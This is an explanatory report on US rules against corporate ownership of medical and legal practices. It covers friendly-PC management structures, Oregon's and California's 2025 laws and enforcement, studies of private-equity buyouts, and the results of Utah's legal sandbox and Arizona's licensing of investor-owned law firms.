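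Congress went further with the Health Maintenance Organization Act of 1973. A health maintenance organization, or HMO, provides its members' care for a fixed payment in advance, which the Nixon administration hoped would hold down costs. The Act set federal standards for HMOs and overrode state laws that stood in the way of HMOs meeting those standards. States could no longer require a qualifying HMO to get a medical society's approval, fill its board with doctors, or follow other rules that would prevent it from operating as the Act required. A qualifying HMO could employ salaried doctors or, like Kaiser, contract with a group of doctors. States could still enforce their bans against everyone else, including clinics that charged by the visit.

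In 1979 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, ruled that the restrictions on contract practice and advertising in the association's ethics code unreasonably restrained trade. A federal appeals court upheld most of the commission's order in 1980. The order bound the association but not the states, so the statutes and court decisions that had developed alongside the code remained in force.

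Scholars still disagree about whether dropping the doctrine harmed patients. Huberfeld thinks it is a relic, partly because doctors in their own practices also respond to money, which is why federal and state laws restrict them from referring patients to businesses they own. Hampton (1998), in *Resurrection of the Prohibition on the Corporate Practice of Medicine*, argues that dropping it let insurers shift their financial risks onto doctors in ways that patients cannot see. Huberfeld is right that doctors without an employer already have a conflict of interest, but an employer can add another, as the coal miners found.

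### The harms alleged

Five harms recur in the court decisions, the ethics codes and the complaints about company doctors. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Alleged harm | What critics feared | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Divided loyalty | The doctor serves whoever pays him at the patient's expense. | Strongest of the five. The black lung readings support it, though each side may have hired doctors who already leaned its way. Miners' complaints about company doctors fit it too. The evidence concerns employers, whom the ban mostly spared. |
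| Lay control | Unlicensed owners decide matters that need professional judgment. | Moderate. The Iowa Supreme Court described a company where laymen set every policy, but did not need to show that care had suffered. In *Parker* the man in charge was a dentist. |
| Excessive caseloads | Fixed or low pay forces doctors to see too many patients too quickly. | Weak. Lauer lists underpayment and insufficient treatment among doctors' complaints, and Parker's manuals taught ways to save time, but neither gives a count of patients per doctor. |
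| Commercial exploitation | Companies sell useless or unnecessary treatment for profit. | Good for the sellers of secret cures. Weak for ordinary clinics, and for the nonprofit plans that the profession also opposed. |
| No accountable person | Nobody with a license to lose answers for the company's decisions. | Mixed. Boards could not discipline lay owners, but they could suspend the dentists and doctors. Courts widened the gap by excusing some corporations from liability for the professionals they hired. |

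## How do the medical bans work today, and do they protect patients?

The medical bans still in force stop investors from owning a medical practice but not from owning the company that runs it. Usually, a doctor owns a professional corporation, which employs the clinical staff and treats the patients. Investors own a management company, which rents the offices, sends out the bills and supplies the software. A service contract sets the fee that the professional corporation pays for these services. A stock transfer agreement, also called a continuity or succession agreement, specifies when the doctor must give up the shares and who gets them.

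Lawyers call this the "friendly PC" model because the owner of the professional corporation (PC) is on good terms with the investor. *Corporate practice of medicine enforcement* (2026), a review by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the model as widely accepted even in states that actively enforce their bans.

### Where the money and the control go

Suppose the man with the bleeding gums goes to a clinic that collects $5 million a year. Dr. Lee owns all the shares in its professional corporation, which spends $3 million on doctors and nurses, including her own salary. The management company spends $1.2 million on rent, billing, software and office staff. That leaves a profit of $800,000, and the service contract determines how the two companies divide it.

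| Fee in the service contract | Annual fee | Management company's profit | Left in Dr. Lee's corporation | Extra fee if the clinic collects another $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs plus 10% | $1,320,000 | $120,000 | $680,000 | None |
| Flat fee | $1,950,000 | $750,000 | $50,000 | None |
| 39% of revenue | $1,950,000 | $750,000 | $50,000 | $195,000 |

Under the flat fee, Dr. Lee owns the whole practice and keeps a sixteenth of the profit. The percentage fee adds a conflict of interest, because the company earns more whenever the clinic's doctors order more tests. Buchalter (2015), another law firm, notes that rules against sharing medical fees with unlicensed people often prohibit percentage fees, and DLA Piper considers the other two types safer. But a company that resets a flat fee every year to take whatever the clinic has left over would profit from additional tests in much the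 same way.

The stock transfer agreement matters more than the fee. Suppose it requires Dr. Lee to sell her shares for $100, whenever the management company asks, to any licensed doctor the company names. If the company wants ten-minute appointments and she refuses, it can replace her with an owner who agrees. The clinic would still look lawful on paper because a licensed doctor would own every share. Dr. Lee may be unable to replace the company, since some management contracts run for many years and give the practice few ways out. The agreements also have an innocent use, which is to provide a new lawful owner quickly if Dr. Lee dies or loses her license. Lenders want that assurance.

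Private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and debt to resell them at a profit, often work through management companies. According to *Private Equity in Orthopaedics* (2026), a firm typically buys one large practice, adds smaller ones to it and sells the combined practice after three to seven years. The American Medical Association's *Private equity firing wrongly crossed into practicing medicine* reports 75 private equity investments in doctors' practices in 2012 and 484 in 2021.

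### What doctors must decide, and who is exempt

Besides tests, referrals and treatment, the Medical Board of California reserves to doctors the number of patients they see in a given time and the hours they work. It also reserves several business decisions that it thinks give control over care:

- who owns patients' records and what goes into them
- hiring and firing clinical staff on grounds of competence
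- the terms on which the practice contracts with insurers
- how the practice codes and bills its services
- which medical equipment and supplies it buys

An unlicensed manager may advise on all of these, but a doctor must make or approve the final decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the list in *Envision Lawsuit Motion to Dismiss Denied* (2022) and let a suit against Envision, which staffs emergency departments, go ahead.

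The Medical Board of California (2011) says that people who make decisions about care should understand how those decisions affect its quality, owe a duty to put the patient first, and answer to the board. These reasons closely match the old fears of lay control, divided loyalty and missing accountability. Dr. Lee would formally meet all three standards. She would make every decision on the list, and the board could discipline her for a bad one, but she would decide knowing that the company could replace her.

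According to a 2015 American Medical Association issue brief, every state lets professional corporations practice medicine, and many let hospitals employ doctors. These exemptions usually come with a promise not to interfere. Certain Texas hospitals, including those in counties with fewer than 50,000 people, may employ doctors but may not discipline them for reasonably advocating for patient care. In Illinois, the hospital and the doctor sign a statement that the hospital will not unreasonably control the doctor's judgment. Louisiana's medical board objects to a business corporation employing a doctor only if the employer substitutes its judgment for the doctor's.

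Some nonprofits and health plans are also exempt from the bans. Oregon exempts nonprofit corporations that treat migrant, rural, homeless and other underserved patients under a federal program. California lets licensed health plans employ doctors, but the plans must show that financial managers do not hinder medical decisions, according to the California Legislature's analysis of a 2025 bill.

These exemptions cover a large part of American medicine. *Growth of Private Equity and Hospital Consolidation in Primary Care* (2025) reports that health systems or corporate entities employ more than three-fourths of doctors. A hospital that pays a doctor's salary can pressure her just as a management company can, so divided loyalty alone does not explain why states exempt hospitals but restrict management companies.

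### Oregon bans the replaceable owner

Oregon's high court barred corporations from owning medical practices or employing doctors in 1947. Oregon's *Senate Bill 951* (2025) states in its preamble that many businesses have since "sought to circumvent the ban through complex ownership structures." Governor Tina Kotek signed the bill on June 9, 2025, and amendments to it on July 24, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

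Under the amended text in the Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 3410* (2025), a management company and its owners, officers, employees and contractors may not together hold a majority of the shares in a practice the company manages. If Dr. Lee drew a salary from the management company, she could no longer own the clinic. The company may restrict the transfer of her shares only under conditions such as her death, disability, loss of license or indictment for fraud. A quarrel over ten-minute appointments would not by itself allow a restriction, but a breach of the management contract would, and a company that drafted the contract broadly might be able to treat the quarrel as a breach.

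The company also may not have the final say over doctors' pay and schedules, staffing levels, the time a doctor spends with a patient, prices, billing policy or contracts with insurers, if its control affects clinical decisions or the quality of care. Contract terms that allow any of this are void.

These rules took effect on January 1, 2026, for management companies and practices formed on or after June 9, 2025. Those that already existed have until January 1, 2029, to comply. Hospitals, nursing homes and many behavioral health providers are exempt. A telemedicine company without a clinic in Oregon is exempt from the majority-ownership rule, so a doctor on its payroll may own the practice, but the limits on control and on share transfers still apply. Companies that build online clinics around AI models could use that exemption.

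No state agency can enforce the new rules in Senate Bill 951, although the Oregon Medical Board still enforces the older requirement that doctors own the majority of a practice. Doctors and practices that lose money because of a violation can sue for damages or an injunction, but the bill doesn't give patients that right.

The first major test came in the spring of 2026. PeaceHealth, a hospital system, decided not to renew its contract with Eugene Emergency Physicians, a doctor-owned group that had served local emergency rooms for 35 years. It planned to bring in ApolloMD, a Georgia-based management company that would work through a group called Lane Emergency Physicians. In their *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Eugene doctors called that group "a front organization" and asked a federal court to dissolve it. ApolloMD's chief executive, Dr. Yogin Patel, said the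 company does not infringe on how its doctors practice, according to Michigan Public (2026).

Judge Mustafa Kasubhai asked at a hearing whether the arrangement was "a shell game." Today's Hospitalist's *ED physicians in Oregon who fought being replaced by a staffing firm* reports that he also said ApolloMD could conceal any control it exercised over the local group if the two had no written contracts. The article also relays a report that he concluded ApolloMD officials had lied under oath about who would run the group. After four days of hearings, PeaceHealth dropped its plan and agreed to a three-year deal with the Eugene doctors, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Oregon Lawsuit Validates State Law Targeting Corporate Control of Medicine* (2026). PeaceHealth gave way before any ruling, so the case sets no precedent on what the law means, although some Oregon legislators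 announced it as a court victory. The case does show that doctors can use the law to pressure a hospital even though no agency enforces it.

### California's new law and its enforcement campaign

The California Legislature took a narrower approach in *Senate Bill No. 351* (2025), which the governor approved on October 6, 2025, and which took effect in January 2026. It bars private equity groups and hedge funds from interfering with the judgment of doctors and dentists or controlling the matters on the Medical Board's list. It voids contract terms that would let them do so, as well as terms that stop departing doctors from competing with the practice or criticizing its care. The Attorney General can seek court orders and recover legal costs. The law's definitions exclude hospitals and hospital systems.

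Health Exec's *California passes law to regulate private equity activity in healthcare* quotes lawyers who think these requirements "largely reflect existing California case law and Medical Board of California guidance." That seems right about the list of reserved decisions, but the Attorney General now has a statute aimed specifically at investors. A companion measure, AB 1415, generally requires 90 days' notice to a state office before covered health care deals. It does not change the ban itself, according to PublicCEO's *Carbon Health Settlement Adds to California's Growing Scrutiny of MSO* (2026).

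Senate Bill 351 does not mention stock transfer agreements. An appeal, *Art Center Holdings v. WCE CA Art*, concerns whether California's older law allows them. According to Sidley's *Corporate Practice of Medicine Update* (2026), the agreement in that case moved ownership of a practice to another licensed person when certain events occurred, and the management company ultimately controlled one of those events. In 2024 a Los Angeles trial court found that the defendants had practiced medicine without a license. They could move the practice "from a doctor they disagreed with to a doctor of their choosing," as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *California AG Challenges the Enforceability of Succession Agreements in CPOM Models* (2026).

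Lawyers disagree about how far that decision reaches. Watkins, Saran and Franco (2026), in *California Attorney General Files Amicus Brief Scrutinizing Continuity Agreements*, stress that the company had replaced the doctor for a reason the court saw as clinical, so replacements for other reasons might be lawful. But the court also wrote that "even the presence of such agreements" breaks the ban. The California Attorney General takes the broader view in a brief summarized in *Attorney General Bonta Files Amicus Brief in Defense of California's Ban* (2026), arguing that a company with the right to replace the owner with a doctor of its choice effectively owns the practice. DLA Piper notes that the brief applies this even to a right the company never uses. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, opposes a blanket rule and wants courts to decide case by case whether the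 company unduly influences clinical decisions. The appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026.

The Attorney General's argument is persuasive for a clinic like Dr. Lee's. An owner who knows that the company can replace her may agree to shorter appointments without being told to, and a court looking for interference would find none. The medical association's approach suits agreements that take effect only when the owner dies or loses her license.

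In June 2026 the California Attorney General reached a settlement with Carbon Health, which runs more than 80 clinics, 54 of them in California. According to the announcement, contracts let the management company replace the doctor who owned the clinics, while a doctor who tried to replace the company risked losing the practice. DLA Piper adds that the company controlled hiring, firing and pay for licensed staff, and that the practices could borrow only from the company, at above-market rates.

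Carbon Health agreed to restructure and pay $4.4 million, and its co-founder agreed to pay $100,000, subject to court approval. The company had filed for bankruptcy, so the state may not collect the full amount. *California Attorney General Escalates Attack on PC-MSO Model*, by Foley & Lardner, the firm that represented Carbon Health, suggests that a court might have decided differently. The Attorney General's announcement describes overcharges, double billing and misleading claims about insurance, but it identifies no patient who received worse treatment because of the company's control. Ordinary consumer law could have dealt with the billing.

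A month earlier the state had settled with Aspen Dental, a management company for dental offices. The judgment bars it from hiring or evaluating clinical staff, setting clinicians' pay or charging fees based on revenue. The company also had to pay $2 million in penalties and $300,000 to consumers.

Other states have split over new restrictions. Vermont's Act 133, in force since July 1, 2026, bars private equity groups and hedge funds from controlling clinical standards, staffing or prices, and lets health care providers sue. North Carolina's medical board handles an estimated 30 to 40 corporate practice cases a year, and treats restrictions on a doctor's right to sell the practice as evidence that the manager is its true owner. But in June 2026 the state's legislature failed to pass a bill that would have barred doctors who own a practice from investing alongside non-doctors in its management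 company. Similar bills failed in Maine, Minnesota, New Hampshire and Washington.

### What happens to patients when investors buy in

Investors don't choose hospitals or practices at random, so researchers compare changes at the ones investors bought with changes at similar ones they didn't buy. If emergency visits fell by 5% among patients of the purchased practices and by 4% among patients of the others, researchers would attribute the extra percentage point to the purchase. This method, called difference-in-differences, fails if the two groups were already following different trends.

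Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, studied doctors' practices that private equity firms bought between 2016 and 2022. They matched 24,397 Medicare patients of those practices with 121,939 others of similar age and health, and of the same sex, race and state. Over the 18 months after a purchase, hospital admissions did not change significantly. Emergency visits fell by 1.36%, or about one visit per 500 patients every three months. The margin of error for preventable admissions runs from a 4% fall to a 5% rise, so the study rules out a large increase but not a small one. The patients had traditional Medicare, so the results don't cover children or most working-age adults.

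The evidence on hospitals is mixed. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (2022) covered more than 21 million Medicare patients with one of five conditions. Among heart attack patients, the 30-day death rate was 1.4 percentage points lower after a private equity purchase. There were no significant differences for the other four conditions or in spending. *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* reports that adverse events such as falls and infections rose by 25.4% among Medicare patients at hospitals bought by private equity firms, compared with other hospitals. Both findings could be correct, because a hospital might treat heart attacks better while cutting the staff who prevent falls.

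The evidence on cost is more consistent. *Private Equity Acquisition of Gastroenterology Practices and Colonoscopy Price and Quality* (2025) identifies ten earlier studies of doctors' practices that used comparison groups. Those that measured prices, spending or the amount of care almost always found increases after private equity firms bought practices, in specialties from skin and eye care to anesthesia. Billing records seldom show whether added care was useful or wasteful.

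Patients can also lose their doctor when the investor sells the practice. *Sale of Private Equity–Owned Physician Practices and Physician Turnover* (Berquist, Klarnet and Dafny, 2025) studied 1,215 doctors, comparing those whose practices private equity owners had sold with others in the same specialties and local markets. Within two years of the sale, doctors in the sold practices were 16.5 percentage points more likely to be working elsewhere. Those who left were more likely to join very large practices.

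### A formality or a relic?

People who want a stricter ban and people who want to abolish it agree that it no longer keeps companies out of medicine. *A Doctrine in Name Only* (Zhu et al., 2023) describes ways in which non-doctors still own and control practices, and Oregon's legislative staff cited it in their analysis of Senate Bill 951. People who want a stricter ban think states should prohibit the contracts that make a doctor's ownership nominal. Representative Cyrus Javadi, a Republican sponsor of the bill, defended it in Governing as a ban on interference, not investment.

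The Mercatus Center's *Corporate Medicine* argues that the ban is obsolete. Like Huberfeld, it questions whether doctors were ever free of financial motives, and it adds that the solo practitioner is long gone and that differing state rules make it risky to build a medical business across state lines. It also objects that a doctor and an unlicensed partner cannot form a single company in which one treats patients and the other runs the office. That overstates the burden, since a management contract lets them divide the work this way, though it requires a second company and more legal fees. Optum's Oregon medical director, Philip Cap, was blunter at a forum in Eugene after many doctors had left the company there, saying that the "experiment of physician-directed health care" had not worked.

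Academic opinion has moved toward stricter enforcement. UNLV's *The Corporate Practice of Medicine* notes that until recently most commentators wanted the ban to give way, but that private equity has revived interest in enforcing it. Brian Monnich was an earlier exception. In 2001 he proposed using the ban to control medical practice over the internet.

The ownership studies do not settle this argument because none of them tests the ban. Many states let hospitals employ doctors, so hospital results reveal little about a rule that mainly restricts who can own practices. Dixit and colleagues compared patients within the same state, so their results cannot show the effect of differences between state laws. Their comparison patients may also have had doctors who worked for a hospital system, so the study compares one kind of owner with a mixture of others.

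The studies bear on what a stricter ban could achieve. If prices rise because a large group can demand more from insurers, a rule that protects doctors' clinical judgment will not lower them unless it also ends the investor's control over insurance contracts, as Oregon's does. If investors' purchases of primary care practices don't send more patients to the hospital, the case for a ban in primary care depends more on cost, turnover and the risk of interference than on proven injury.

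Oregon could provide a better test. Its limits on control already apply to newly formed practices but will not cover older ones until 2029. Until then, researchers could compare the two groups, if enough new practices open and the researchers can account for other differences between new and old practices.

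## What did Utah's legal sandbox show?

In August 2020, Utah's supreme court opened a regulatory sandbox, a program that waives certain rules for approved firms for a limited time and under monitoring. Firms could ask the court to waive the rule restricting nonlawyer ownership, the rules against unauthorized practice of law, or both. Arizona launched a reform the same year but kept its unauthorized practice rules, according to LawNext's *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025). Utah was therefore the better place to learn whether a company could safely sell legal advice produced by software.

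### How the program worked

Firms applied to a new Office of Legal Services Innovation. A committee of volunteers reviewed the applications, and the court made the final decisions. The court regulated firms, not individuals. According to the Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026), Utah, unlike Arizona, never required a firm to appoint a compliance attorney.

The office graded applicants by how far they departed from an ordinary law firm. At the low-innovation level, lawyers still did most of the work, and the change was usually in who owned the firm or shared its fees. Moderate-innovation firms used nonlawyers or software with some lawyer involvement. High-innovation firms would have little or none. A chatbot that told the man with the broken leg to refuse the insurer's $18,000, with no lawyer checking the answer, would have belonged at the high level.

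Firms reported how many services they provided, to how many clients, in which areas of law, and whether a lawyer or a nonlawyer delivered each service. The office published totals of these figures and of any complaints almost every month from October 2020 to January 2024.

*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) gives the fullest account of the results. They wrote it for the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System (IAALS), a research organization at the University of Denver. IAALS is not a neutral judge, because Utah built the sandbox largely on a model that IAALS published in 2019, but Cornett and her colleagues openly acknowledge that their data are limited.

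The office counted three harms. The first was an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result, which the injured man would have suffered if bad advice from a sandbox firm had led him to settle for much less than his claim was worth. He would have suffered the second if ignorance or bad advice had made him miss the deadline to sue, and the third if he had paid for a service he did not need. The 2019 model also counted overpaying and never seeking legal help, as Cornett and colleagues point out, but Utah left both out.

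Utah also changed the test for a bad result. Under the 2019 model, a result was bad if the client did worse than with the next best alternative, which for many people is having no lawyer. Utah's definition dropped that comparison. But under the court's own order, risk should be measured against the legal services people can currently get, so the office needed a baseline that its harm categories did not provide.

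### Checking the arithmetic

By January 2024 the court had received 105 applications and had 51 authorized firms, and the program had delivered 76,216 services. Only 33 firms had reported any data. The 14 moderate-innovation firms delivered 58% of the services. Business matters were the largest category, followed by immigration and military matters. Housing appeared in the published rankings in most months until August 2022, but not after that.

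Lawyers provided most of the services. In one chart, Cornett and colleagues attribute 60,284 services to lawyers and 13,932 to nonlawyers (people or software) working with lawyer involvement, which together fall 2,000 short of the total. The nonlawyer share is 21%, as the text reports, if the lawyer count is right, but about 18% if the nonlawyer count is right.

The complaint figures have a larger error. The office had received 14 complaints, 9 of them about one of the three harms. The evaluation gives the overall rate as one complaint per 4,011 services, which would require 19 complaints. It also puts complaints at less than 0.01% of services, but they were 0.018%, or 0.012% counting only the harm-related ones. The two rates per service came from the office's January 2024 report, so the error in the 4,011 figure may have started there.

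Other published rates differ. The Stanford researchers counted 20 complaints and reported one harm for every 5,869 services. The Pioneer Institute's *A Better Way to Regulate* gives one complaint for every 2,123 services.

| Source | Complaints | Services per complaint |
|---|---|---|
| IAALS counts, all complaints | 14 | 5,444 |
| IAALS counts, harm-related only | 9 | 8,468 |
| Overall rate printed in the IAALS evaluation | 19 (implied) | 4,011 |
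| Stanford study | 20 | 5,869 (harms only) |
| Pioneer Institute | About 36 (implied, at 76,216 services) | 2,123 |

Some of the spread probably comes from different dates and definitions. All the rates are low, and correcting the arithmetic does not change that.

### What complaint counts miss

A low complaint rate is weak evidence of good advice, because clients often cannot tell good advice from bad. If the injured man had accepted $18,000 for a claim worth $60,000, he might have been pleased with the service. He would have had to see another lawyer to discover the mistake. A client who pays for an unnecessary document may never find out. Nobody knows what proportion of harmed clients complain, but if only one in fifty did, nine complaints would mean 450 harmed clients, or about one for every 170 services.

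The complaint rate is also lower when counted by service than by client. By July 2023, about 24,000 people had received 60,798 services, or roughly two and a half each, so the chance that a given client complained was about two and a half times the rate per service.

There is also no comparable rate for ordinary lawyers. The Pioneer Institute calls Utah's rate "on par or better than traditional lawyers," but Cornett and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks equivalent data for traditional legal services. A state bar can count the cases it opens against lawyers, but not how many legal services lawyers provide. A complaint to a sandbox office also differs from a bar complaint or a malpractice suit. The Utah figures therefore cannot show whether sandbox firms were safer or more dangerous than law firms.

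Audits could have filled part of this gap, because an auditor can recognize bad advice that a client would miss. The office carried out three, all of moderate-innovation firms. It found no material or substantial harm and judged the services at least satisfactory. The audits are better evidence than the complaints, but they cover only a few firms.

In March 2023 the court wrote to the Utah State Bar that it had "very little data" on whether the reforms were benefiting consumers, and it required firms to survey their clients. When Cornett and colleagues wrote, they could still find little usable client feedback. In early 2025 the office replaced the monthly reports on its website with a short table.

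### The software that ran

The result that matters most for AI is that no firm ever offered legal advice without a lawyer. The court authorized one high-innovation firm, which never opened and later withdrew. The monthly counts still included it in February 2023, at least nineteen months after its authorization. A draft report by a working group of the Utah Supreme Court (2026), dated August 26, lists three authorized firms whose services included software:

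- 1Law, which handled personal injury and other matters
- Superlegal, also called Lawgeex, which reviewed contracts
- Rasa Legal, which helped people clear their criminal records and has since left the program

All three were moderate-innovation firms, so lawyers had some part in the work. The draft does not report how much the lawyers checked. A lawyer who reads every contract review is a safeguard, but one who writes the software's rules and reads only a sample of the results might miss an error in a particular client's case.

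Under the office's reporting categories, firms counted document-completion software with lawyer involvement together with lawyers' own work, and other software together with human nonlawyers. The published totals therefore do not show how many services software delivered, so readers cannot calculate a complaint rate for software from them.

The working group thinks the sandbox was "ahead of its time." When the court opened it, legal software mostly assembled documents and automated office tasks, and no commercially significant large language model was publicly available. The group estimates that advanced AI became minimally capable of complex legal tasks in 2025. By then people were getting legal advice directly from general chatbots, whose makers had not asked Utah for permission. SixFifty, a legal software company that applied early, chose to operate outside the sandbox and rely on disclaimers.

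Document software could have worked without a lawyer in 2020, perhaps for simple matters such as clearing a minor conviction. The one firm authorized to try this approach held its approval for well over a year without opening. The sources do not explain why, but wider complaints about the program suggest that technology was not the only obstacle.

An earlier interim report to the Utah Supreme Court (2026) said its working group had not seen a conspicuous increase in risk to consumers when nonlawyers or technology took part in law firms' work. That judgment covers firms in which lawyers remained involved, so it doesn't show how often a model working alone would give the injured man bad advice.

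### Why firms left

The Stanford researchers counted 39 participating firms in 2022 and 11 in April 2025. The court's own decisions caused much of the decline. The office paused applications in February 2023, when the total stood at 105. In March 2023 the court added a requirement that firms try to reach people the legal market served poorly. In September 2024 it required each firm to show that its authorization would help underserved people in Utah, and ordered out any firm that could not.

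The court said some low-innovation firms were using a disproportionate share of the office's resources. According to the interim report, some firms based outside Utah had used the program to market themselves without showing any benefit to Utahns. By February 2025 the program had also stopped accepting immigration work, its second-largest category a year earlier.

The sandbox was short of money throughout. Grants paid for the first two years. The office usually had two full-time employees, and none of the people vetting applications were technology experts. In March 2023 the court introduced fees, including an annual charge of $250 plus 0.5% of a firm's sandbox revenue. In early 2025 the office announced a flat annual fee of $5,000. Under the earlier formula, a firm that earned $100,000 in the sandbox would have owed $750.

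Lawyers' opposition also played a part, though it is hard to measure how much. People who ran the program told Cornett and colleagues that resistance from parts of the profession had shaped the court's approach, and much of the feedback behind the 2023 changes came from the bar. The court also moved the program's administration to the Utah State Bar, which had to pay for the program's director. An organization of lawyers therefore helped run a program that licensed their competitors, although the court still made the final decision on admissions.

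Firms described more ordinary problems, including long waits for decisions and business models that were lawful in Utah but not in neighboring states. Nobody could tell them what would happen to their permission when the program ended. According to the working group's draft, investors lost interest as the rules kept changing. The decline is therefore poor evidence that the services failed, and the low harm counts do not explain it either. It does suggest that a small office cannot easily vet companies one by one while also collecting good data on them.

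### Was it worth the cost?

In May 2026, Cornett and colleagues published IAALS's cost-benefit study of the program's first three years. They estimate that each dollar spent on the program produced $1.17 to $1.71 in value.

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the office and of judges', staff and volunteers' time | $1.27 million | $1.53 million |
| Clients' savings on lawyers' fees | $0.96 million | $1.19 million |
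| Clients' savings on missed work, childcare, travel and similar costs | $0.32 million | $0.74 million |
| Court time linked to similar cases | $0.20 million | $0.68 million |
| Value per dollar spent | $1.17 | $1.71 |

The estimated savings on fees assume that 18% to 20% of the services went to people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer, and that each of those services replaced one hour of a lawyer's time at $250 to $260. Sandbox services cost $162 on average, so the estimated saving is $88 to $98 per service. The one-hour assumption is cautious, since many legal problems take longer.

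Other parts of the calculation are less careful. The researchers had almost no data on missed work and similar costs, so they assumed that affected clients saved between 0.05% and 0.10% of the median household income on them. The calculation also includes the value of court time, although according to the study this step "does not estimate actual cost savings to the courts." Without court time, the range falls to between $1.01 and $1.26.

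The range also understates the uncertainty, because its endpoints are the low benefits divided by the low costs and the high benefits divided by the high costs. The program would have returned about 97 cents on the dollar if benefits were low and costs high, and about $2.06 if benefits were high and costs low.

The study leaves out the largest effects. Under its assumptions, about four-fifths of the services went to people who would otherwise have had no lawyer. At $162 each, those services cost roughly $8 million. The study does not count that spending as a cost, put a value on the legal help, or subtract anything for bad advice. The true return could be far higher than $1.71 if the help was good, or negative if much of it was poor. The study shows that the program was cheap to run for the number of people it reached, but the value of the help they received is unknown.

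The interim report is more skeptical about access to justice. According to the report, no alternative business structure (a licensed law firm that nonlawyers may wholly or partly own) has shown a measurable effect on access. The report's one positive example is a firm that gave its paralegal an ownership share.

### What follows in 2027

The court planned to run the sandbox for two years, then extended it to seven, ending in the fall of 2027. In 2025 it set up a committee to recommend what should replace it. In February 2026 the group studying ownership was considering letting nonlawyers own up to 49% of a law firm. All owners would owe fiduciary duties to clients, and nonlawyer owners could not interfere with lawyers' professional judgment. Firms would register and report instead of being vetted in advance. The group advised against abolishing Rule 5.4 completely.

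The August draft on AI proposes a much larger change. It would exempt technology-based legal services, including AI, from Utah's unauthorized practice rule if the provider gave conspicuous notice of three things:

- The tool is not an attorney and does not provide the same service as a human lawyer.
- No attorney-client privilege protects the conversation, so it could be used in a lawsuit.
- The tool can make mistakes and is no substitute for a licensed person's advice.

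Consumers would keep any other legal remedies they have. The working group had not decided whether to require some lawyer involvement, as Colorado's enforcement policy does, or none, as in Texas.

If the court chose the Texas approach, a company could let its chatbot tell the injured man to refuse the $18,000, with no lawyer involved and no application to the state. The draft would then permit the kind of service that the sandbox was meant to test but never did, and without the sandbox's reporting, Utah would learn less about any harm. The working group responds that people already use such chatbots and the current rules seldom stop them, so a notice would at least add some protection. That is a reasonable argument for doing something about existing chatbots, but the draft cites no evidence that a notice works.

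The working group also advised against keeping the sandbox open just to wait for fully autonomous legal AI. It suggested that if a company later sought a license for such a system, the court should work with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a state agency with its own sandbox. That office has a staff of five, including at least one person with expertise in machine learning, and had taken on only three companies since May 2024. The draft still needed review by the bar's enforcement staff and public comment, and the court had not adopted any of it by September 2, 2026, when the working group was due to discuss it.

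## What happened where outside investors could own law firms?

Unlike Utah, which ran a temporary test, Arizona changed its rules permanently. In August 2020 the Arizona Supreme Court voted unanimously to repeal Rule 5.4, the ban on fee sharing and nonlawyer ownership, and in January 2021 it began to license alternative business structures. It kept its rules against unauthorized practice, so an investor could own the firm that advised the man with the broken leg, but a lawyer still had to tell him whether to take the $18,000. IAALS's *Alternative Business Structures in the U.S.* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that a third of Utah's authorized firms, but none of Arizona's, were using nonlawyers or technology to practice law. Arizona therefore provides evidence about outside ownership but very little about software that gives legal advice.

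The court's task force saw "no compelling reason" to keep Rule 5.4, because other ethics rules already protected clients and lawyers' independence, according to the Stanford Center on the Legal Profession (2024). It also noted that the average small-firm lawyer earned $422 a day before overhead, and that many had wanted to go into business with other professionals. In 1909, New York's lawyers had used their falling incomes as an argument for keeping corporations out of law practice.

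### What a license requires

In Arizona, a firm applies to a committee appointed by the chief justice, and the court makes the final decision. The state checks the background of anyone who can direct the firm or who holds a large stake in it. Until December 2025, the threshold for a large stake was 10%. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration § 7-209* (2025) raised it to 25%, so five investors who each hold 20% of a firm and don't direct it could now own all of it without background checks.

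Every firm must also appoint a compliance lawyer, who must be an active member of the State Bar of Arizona with decision-making authority in the firm. This lawyer must make sure that the firm's lawyers and owners follow the ethics rules and that only authorized people practice law. The lawyer must also report serious breaches to the State Bar and audit the firm twice a year. Both the firm and its compliance lawyer can lose their licenses, which answers the New York court's complaint in 1910 that nobody could disbar a corporation.

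The safeguard has weak points. The firm pays the compliance lawyer who supervises it, and that lawyer may be an independent contractor who serves as many as three firms. The lawyer must write up each audit and keep the report, but the rule does not require sending it to the court. A firm must disclose whether it carries malpractice insurance, but the disclosure rule does not require it to buy any.

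Arizona has readily licensed law firms with outside investors. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Annual Report of the Committee on Alternative Business Structures* (2025) records that the court granted 51 licenses in 2024 and refused none. Three staff members ran the program, with some outside help to clear a backlog of 79 applications. Several committee members also earned money advising applicants, according to LawNext's account of an investigation by The Arizona Republic. An ethics expert told the Republic that those members should step down.

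Arizona had 19 licensed firms in 2022, 69 in December 2023 and 136 in April 2025. By April 2026 it had approved more than 150 applications, according to The Washington Times (2026).

### Why so many firms handle injury claims

In December 2023 about 25 of the 69 firms worked on personal injury or mass torts, which are claims by many people over the same product or event. Injury claims suit investors unusually well because clients pay nothing up front, the firm takes a share of whatever they win, and advertising brings in more clients. Other firms do different work. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, opened a law firm for business clients, and Rasa Legal, which had also taken part in Utah's sandbox, clears criminal records for $250.

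Suppose an investor-owned firm signs up the injured man through a billboard, then refers his case to a lawyer in his own state for 40% of that lawyer's fee. If the lawyer charges a third and settles for $18,000, the fee is $6,000, and the firm receives $2,400 for an advertisement and a phone call. If the lawyer holds out for $60,000, the firm receives $8,000, perhaps two years later. The firm would earn more from the larger settlement, but it might earn more still by spending its money on finding the next hundred clients. Outside ownership gives a firm more money to act on this incentive, but lawyer-owned firms have the same incentive, since they also advertise and refer cases for a share of the fee.

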